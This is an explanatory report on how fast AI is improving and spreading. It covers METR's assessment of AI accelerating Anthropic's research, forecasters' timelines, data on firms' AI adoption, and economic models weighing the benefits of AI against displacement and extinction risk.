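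The company's overall progress would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of overall progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. With this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a gain of about 3.5-fold. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code than people would, or code that nobody needs, either of which would lower the result.

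### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of AI speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, ending on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

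METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

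The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overstatement. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make its own series the better guide.

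METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this guess means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 2.7 times as productive to reach that pace, which is close to Kwa's earlier estimate from the volume of code.

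Staff polls gave much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, the same formula would give almost four times the overall pace, which is more than METR found under any analysis. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In one of its earlier experiments, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

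Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

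In his reply to the report, Naam says that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which fits the lower figure for all developers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This is a stronger objection to the 80% than to the 1.9. METR's public findings rule out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers or run more experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

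Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, does not appear to have responded to the new report, but he made two relevant arguments in May, which Clawdbytes (2026) summarises. The first is that METR's time horizons cover software tasks in controlled conditions. The new report has a similar limitation, since Anthropic's index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check. His second argument is that much of Mythos's improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and test programs, and less from larger models. He may be right, but a model with tools can speed up research just as well, so this argument gives little reason to expect more time to prepare.

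Progress that would have taken three years at the old pace takes about 19 months at 1.9 times that pace and 26 months at 1.4 times. The figure for all developers is better for most plans, because employers and governments face the whole industry's models. Neither figure shows that the acceleration will cause further acceleration, and METR heard at Anthropic that AI was mostly assisting researchers.

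Some commentators go further. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads to project nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. OpenAI's data gives reason to doubt this. The company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

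### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can take account of things that no trend line includes, such as a war or a shortage of chips. Four groups supply most of the dates in circulation:

- The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds detailed models of AI progress.
- Metaculus is a website that pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.
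- The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors of AI papers in late 2023, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes a set of tests, including an exam and a video game | August 2028 |
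| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
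| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation could be fully automated | 2116 |

Many of these dates are compatible. AI could replace a company's programmers in 2028 and still fall short of the best 10% of diplomats or psychotherapists in 2049. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition depends on the slowest non-physical occupation, so a government can learn very little from its date about when the first large occupation will change. Someone planning for programmers should start from Kokotajlo's question, but the table has no suitable date for care workers.

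The institute's dates also depend on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be later than 2050. AI Impacts asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so its dates don't account for a war or a long halt to AI research.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the answers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be open to automation, yet the AI Impacts respondents put the two events 69 years apart. They probably had no settled view of either date.

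Forecasts of human-level AI have often predicted it too early. In his paper on the intelligence explosion, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Recent forecasts have more often predicted specific achievements too late than too early. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The median date that AI Impacts' respondents gave for machines that do every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed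 up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record. Published in April 2025, it describes AI taking over coding and then research during 2027, which was Kokotajlo's most likely year at the time, though his median was later. Early in 2026 the project judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. However, Mowshowitz points out that a doubling of research speed by October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario.

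This record suggests giving the early dates more weight for well-defined technical tasks, and less weight for everything people do.

### Planning with a range of dates

A planner who aims to be ready by the median date will be too late half the time. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most of a certain kind of office work by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance by 2032. A programme that takes two years to set up would have to start by the end of 2026 to keep the risk of being late to 20%. Waiting until 2030 would raise that risk to 50%.

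Measures that are cheap or useful in any case can begin now. Starting expensive ones now would be wasteful if the work turns out to be safe until 2050, so they can wait for a trigger, an observable event that the planner has agreed in advance to act on. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the measure. If a programme takes two years, a trigger that usually comes one year before the disruption is too late.

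The evidence so far suggests several signals that planners could act on. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, and a planner could act when that figure passes 60%, or 80% if nobody will check the work. Progress across all developers was 1.4 times its earlier rate, and a sustained doubling would justify bringing every deadline forward. Cunningham and colleagues' return on capability was about 9%, and a rise towards the 15% threshold would give some warning that acceleration might become self-sustaining.

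Triggers based on AI's judgement are also useful, because judgement is its weakest area. One would be METR's staff finding an AI-designed evaluation useful, and another would be AI supplying most of the main ideas behind a new frontier model. OpenAI's researchers still mostly credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

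Anthropic's experience shows how a badly specified trigger can fail. The company had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

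The planner therefore has to decide in advance who calculates the number and how to treat the uncertainty. If the estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a planner whose rule is to act once the best estimate passes 1.5 would already have acted, while one whose rule is to act once the whole interval is above 2 would still be waiting. The first rule will cause more false alarms, so it suits measures that are easy to reverse.

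Most of these numbers come from the companies, which can stop publishing them or change how they calculate them. OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to report signs of recursive self-improvement. It has also published data on how well its models predict text during their initial training, and proposed using this to measure the pace of progress, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Until such reporting is compulsory, a planner should include at least one trigger that doesn't depend on what companies publish. An employer or ministry can keep a fixed sample of its own work, test new models on it every few months, and act when the share of the models' work that its staff would accept passes a level chosen in advance.

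## How to estimate how fast societies absorb AI

AI forecasts mostly predict when models will gain certain abilities. Planners also have to estimate how long people will take to put those abilities to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. The AI Futures Project replies that some of the most important effects can occur before ordinary firms adopt AI.

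### Four stages with separate speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides the path from a new model to an effect on society into four stages: invention, application, adoption and diffusion. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure invention, trials with professionals measure applications, surveys measure adoption, and economic indicators measure diffusion. A record score on a mathematics test is therefore evidence only about invention.

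Invention means developing better methods, such as large language models. Its limits include computing costs and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely much on these limits, because they think the later stages would keep AI's impact gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Developers then have to turn a method into a product that works reliably. This took over two decades for self-driving cars, because the cars needed data from driving to improve, and developers could put only as many on the road as was safe. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to improve a product through use separately in each industry, or even each company.

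Adoption is slow because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used one on any given day.

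For AI to spread widely, organisations, laws and professional norms have to change, and it spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have reason to be cautious. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

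They add that AI rarely speeds up the tasks that hold up the work, since earlier technology already sped up the easy parts. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment for reasons other than a lack of good software.

### The case of the electric factory

The main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and David found that only 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1899.

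A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to between 1880 and 1930, and concludes that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and capital. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, electrification took about forty years to reach half of its eventual spread, and productivity surged from 1919 to 1929.

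*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds large gains for those that switched to electric power. It points to finance and infrastructure to explain why so many others didn't. This is compatible with David's account, because by 1905 engineers had had twenty years to learn how to use motors, but it changes what the example implies for AI. If factories waited mainly because they lacked a loan or a power line, AI should spread faster than electricity did, since a small firm can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon. Cheap access will help much less if factories waited mainly because nobody had worked out how to reorganise them.

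The 5% for 1900 is also electric motors' share of all factory power, so the nearest figure for AI is its share of working hours. Generative AI had reached about the same share by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors had taken nearly twenty years. The comparison probably overstates AI's progress, because AI does only part of the work in an hour spent using it. It still gives some reason to doubt that AI will take as long as electricity did.

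### Counting the firms that use AI

The best regular count comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a large sample of American businesses every two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Kent Applied, a consultancy, charts newer figures from the same survey in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026.

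The rise seems to have sped up during 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May. It then rose by nearly five points in less than five months.

Older figures from this survey aren't directly comparable with newer ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and has since asked about use in any business function. The new question also counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements, so the jump between the two series comes partly from the change in wording.

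The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. A ministry concerned with jobs should therefore use the employment figure, which is much higher.

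Surveys of individuals give even higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. The figure for firms is 18%, but weighting firms by employment raises it to 32%, which closes most of the gap. Workers using AI without their employers' knowledge could explain some of the rest, and so could differences in the survey questions.

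Surveys of executives give the highest figure. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern among small firms that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of these firms used AI, but only about 15% had fully built it into their main operations. Firms that sign up for a business course are probably keener than most, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

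### Projecting from two points

Suppose a planner wants to know when half of American firms will use AI. The simplest method is to extend the recent trend in a straight line. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a point a month. At that rate, the remaining 28 points would take 56 months, or about 4.7 years.

New technologies more often follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off. The usual formula for such a curve, the logistic, assumes that the odds of using AI grow by a constant factor. If *p* is the share of firms that use it, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). They were 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, in November and 0.22/0.78, or 0.282, in July, so they grew by a factor of about 1.285 in eight months. Half of firms means odds of 1, and getting there takes

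8 × ln(1/0.282)/ln(1.285) ≈ 40 months,

or about 3.4 years. The same two calculations with the newer figures give earlier dates.

| Survey points | Straight line reaches half of firms | Logistic curve reaches half of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 | After 4.7 years (early 2031) | After 3.4 years (late 2029) |
| 17.3% in early November 2025, 24.6% in late September 2026 | After 3.1 years (autumn 2029) | After 2.2 years (end of 2028) |

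About two more months of data moved the straight-line date by more than a year, which shows that a forecast from two points is unreliable. Rounding alone can change the result substantially. If the first pair was really 17.5% and 22.5%, the straight line takes 3.7 years, but if it was 18.5% and 21.5%, it takes 6.3.

Two data points also aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. The logistic calculation assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If use levels off at 60% of firms, the newer figures give 3.2 years until half of firms use AI, instead of 2.2, and if it levels off at 40%, use never reaches half of firms.

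Over short periods, firms' own plans have been a better guide. In the Census Bureau's survey around the end of 2025, firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and 22% were using it in July. Firms' plans from the start of 2025 also came true. By spring 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, an estimate that turned out slightly too low. A planner can use such answers for next year's budget, but not to set a date in 2030.

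The bigger problem is that a firm counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks, so a law firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has replaced half its paralegals. Half of firms using AI by this measure would be like half of factories having at least one electric lamp. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow diffusion even if every firm said yes by 2030.

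### Output, earnings and jobs

If firms had reorganised around AI, there should be signs of it in their output and earnings. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose coding takes a share *s* of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

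1/(1 − *s* + *s*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. With that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because design, testing and approval would take up all the remaining time. The real figures don't fit the model exactly, since more code isn't the same as faster coding. But the model explains why Narayanan and Kapoor care more about bottlenecks than about how well the AI does its part.

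Large companies show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Across organisations of all sizes, the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) relays that the share scaling agents at smaller organisations was unchanged at 22%, which may partly explain why the overall earnings figure didn't move. New agents may also cost more than they earn in their first year. The flat 37% is therefore consistent with slow absorption, but it doesn't rule out larger gains later.

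Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Both changes are under half a percent a year, and a national economy could absorb them without much trouble if they were spread evenly.

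AI's effect on employment may not be spread evenly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment among the peers grew by 10%, for example, an 11% fall in the exposed jobs would produce this gap.

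AI is a plausible cause, because junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that it does best. Employers may also be hiring fewer beginners instead of laying off staff. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay off a worker. Layoff counts don't include these skipped hires, which most affect people who don't have a job yet.

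Other causes are possible, though. US interest rates rose steeply from 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive by forcing companies to spread the deduction over several years. All three hit programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affects a company's whole staff equally. They still found a gap when they left out technology firms. These checks weaken the other explanations, but a shock that hits particular occupations across many firms could still affect the within-firm comparison.

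Such a large effect is also odd when so few firms say they have changed their staffing. Both findings can be right, since young workers in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The effect is good evidence that these workers are in trouble, and a reason to have help ready for them, but weak evidence that AI is displacing workers in general.

Predictions that AI would displace workers have been wrong before because they equated AI's ability to do a job with its adoption. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites a projection that radiology will grow for decades, and says the reason does not seem to be that radiologists are better than AI at any identified task.

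### Effects that need no slow adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient today. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted as use, so neither figure establishes how much doctors depend on AI.

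Attackers are the clearest exception to slow adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They never meant their argument about jobs to cover misuse. On misuse, they argue that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Their example is programs that find software flaws automatically, which have outperformed people for years and made software safer.

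However, the defenders include schools, hospitals and power grids, the kind of institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly. If attackers take weeks to use a new model and a hospital takes years to install defences against it, slow absorption makes the danger worse. They accept that many such institutions are poorly defended and want governments to invest in them. They think restricting access to models would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are that close behind the best ones. So a planner who accepts their timetable for jobs still needs a much shorter one for security.

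AI companies are another exception. They use their own models first, know how to use them well and face little regulation. AI already seems to be speeding up their research. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce systems capable enough to overcome the remaining obstacles, partly by helping to persuade officials to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model can't remove a legal or organisational bottleneck by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

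AI can also affect a government before most of its staff have changed how they work. The AI Futures Project points out that one official could take a major policy from a single chatbot conversation. It suspects this happened with US tariffs in April 2025, though the US government denies it. Hours of use would be a poor measure of such an effect.

The most general reply is that AI agents may remove the bottlenecks themselves. An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent might learn a company's software, read its documents and suggest a better way to organise the work. The AI Futures Project compares this to hiring an assistant, which a firm can do without rebuilding anything. It also questions the lesson of self-driving cars, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need decades of data. *Lab vs. Life*,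 an analysis of the dispute, describes a related possibility in which an AI that became extremely good at coding would pick up general skills and use them to advance in other fields without much feedback from those fields.

Early evidence suggests that AI agents remove some delays but may add others. In a McKinsey survey cited by Fullstory, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with AI agents, so agents have already removed one source of delay. Fullstory also reports that 80% of the professionals who manage websites and apps spend more time reviewing work because of AI. Fullstory sells software to such teams, so this figure deserves some caution, but it suggests that checking work may replace doing it as the bottleneck. That bottleneck would remain until agents became reliable enough to leave unchecked,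 and some others would remain even then. For example, a legislature would still have to pass a new medical licensing law, even if an agent could draft it in a minute.

### Observations that would favour each side

The measures in the table would help more in deciding between the two views than new benchmark records or national statistics, because they concern how deeply people use AI and what results. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because their view rests on what happens after invention. A few more years of sluggish national statistics wouldn't refute the AI Futures Project either, because its scenario depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces.

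| Measure | Latest value | Favours slow absorption | Favours fast absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week | Use stays at a few hours | Use approaches a full day |
| McKinsey respondents reporting an effect on earnings | 37% | The share stays flat as agents spread | The share rises within a year or two of agents spreading |
| Software output | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, releases up 30% | The gap persists | Releases and downloads catch up |
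| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment 19% below peers | The gap closes as hiring recovers from higher interest rates | The gap spreads to older workers and to more occupations |

Health care is an important test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Kent Applied shows AI use among health care and social assistance businesses rising from 18.1% to 27.6% in under eleven months, which is above the average for all businesses. That doesn't contradict them yet, since using AI to dictate notes counts as use. If regulators and insurers began to let AI make treatment decisions without a doctor's approval within a year or two of a model's release, that would count heavily against them. Strong evidence in their favor would be hospitals still limiting much better models to paperwork and second opinions in 2030.

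## How to choose a pace: the costs of delay and of haste

A planner who has estimated when AI will be able to do certain work, and how quickly people will adopt it, still has to decide whether to try to speed up or slow down either one. Because delay postpones the benefits and haste raises the risk of harm, the best pace depends on how large the benefits and the risk are, and on how much safer the technology becomes while people wait.

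Economists and philosophers have modeled this choice. Some models are about how fast to adopt a technology that already exists, and they can justify going slowly even if AI poses no threat to human survival. Others are about when to launch, or how long to run, an AI that might kill everyone.

### Adopting a technology while learning whether it does harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but could do damage, for example through misuse. Society doesn't know at first how dangerous the technology is, but learns over time. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later.

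A simple example shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years if it is harmless, but has a 20% chance of doing irreversible damage of 200. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. Waiting a year for a small trial to reveal whether it is harmful is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so waiting is better even though immediate adoption is also worthwhile on average. But if users could withdraw the technology after a year, with damage of only 20, adopting it at once would be worth 76, slightly more than waiting.

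Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. More of the benefit of a fast-growing technology comes in later years, so a short wait gives up a smaller share of it, while the possible damage keeps growing.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best outcomes could come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. A company could then let AI write internal software this year, while power grid operators wait for evidence. The argument is weaker for dangers that give no warning, since a slow start helps only if early uses reveal what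 would go wrong in later ones.

### Giving displaced workers time

Even an otherwise harmless technology can arrive too fast for the people whose jobs it takes. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study workers who can't move to new jobs immediately. Suppose a region can find new work for 20,000 people a year. If automation displaces 60,000 at once, those workers wait a year and a half on average and lose 90,000 years of work in total. If it displaces 20,000 a year for three years, most of that loss disappears, but employers get some of the savings later.

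Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on the technology can improve welfare by spreading out the shock, and they derive formulas for how the tax should change over time. The formulas account for existing income taxes and assistance programmes, and for how people may look less hard for new work when policy protects their old jobs. They apply the formulas to the automation of routine jobs, to competition from Chinese imports and to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990, which they conclude should have been more gradual.

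Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers often can't borrow. Suppose a worker's income falls from $50,000 to $20,000 for three years while she retrains, and then recovers. With a loan she could spread the loss over the rest of her career. Without one she has to live on $20,000, just when extra income would help her most. Her employer has no reason to consider this hardship when deciding whether to automate her job, so firms automate too quickly.

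This makes slowing down efficient, so even a government that doesn't care about inequality would want to do it. In a 2022 version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the best policy would raise welfare by 4%, and they found important gains even where the government already provided generous social insurance. A government that could give every displaced worker a cheap loan or enough income support would have less need to slow down.

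Both papers assume that workers have other jobs to go to. If AI eventually did nearly all paid work, a temporary tax would postpone the loss of income without preventing it. Their argument for slowing automation applies only to automation that replaces workers, so it is not a reason to slow an AI system that finds new drugs.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks for how many years people should run a hypothetical AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The United States economy has grown by about 2% a year over the past 150 years.

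Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and *c* consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once, and that survivors enjoy the new level of consumption forever. It is then worth continuing as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*,

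where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from running the AI a little longer and the right side is the gain. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today.

With growth of 10%, the highest yearly risk worth taking even briefly is 10%/6, or about 1.7%. The best choice is therefore never to start if the risk is 2%, but to start and then stop when *v* reaches 10 if it is 1%. How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how much people value additional wealth.

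Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Utility and *v* both equal 6 + ln *c*, so *v* reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, at about 55 times today's consumption. Growing that much at 10% a year takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

Economists measure risk aversion with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility, and they usually assume a higher value. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, and *v* = 7*c* − 1. Then *v* reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7, so people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer.

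| Yearly risk | Risk aversion (γ) | Years to run the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The answer changes so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, life today is worth 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A 40-year run would raise it to 6.98, but with only a 67% chance of survival the expected value is 4.7, below the 6 that people already have. Under logarithmic utility, the same run raises the value of life from 6 to 10. The expected value is then 6.7, which is more than 6, so the gamble is worth taking.

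Jones says his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up, so he also works out the largest one-off risk of extinction people should accept. He assumes that, without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
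| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

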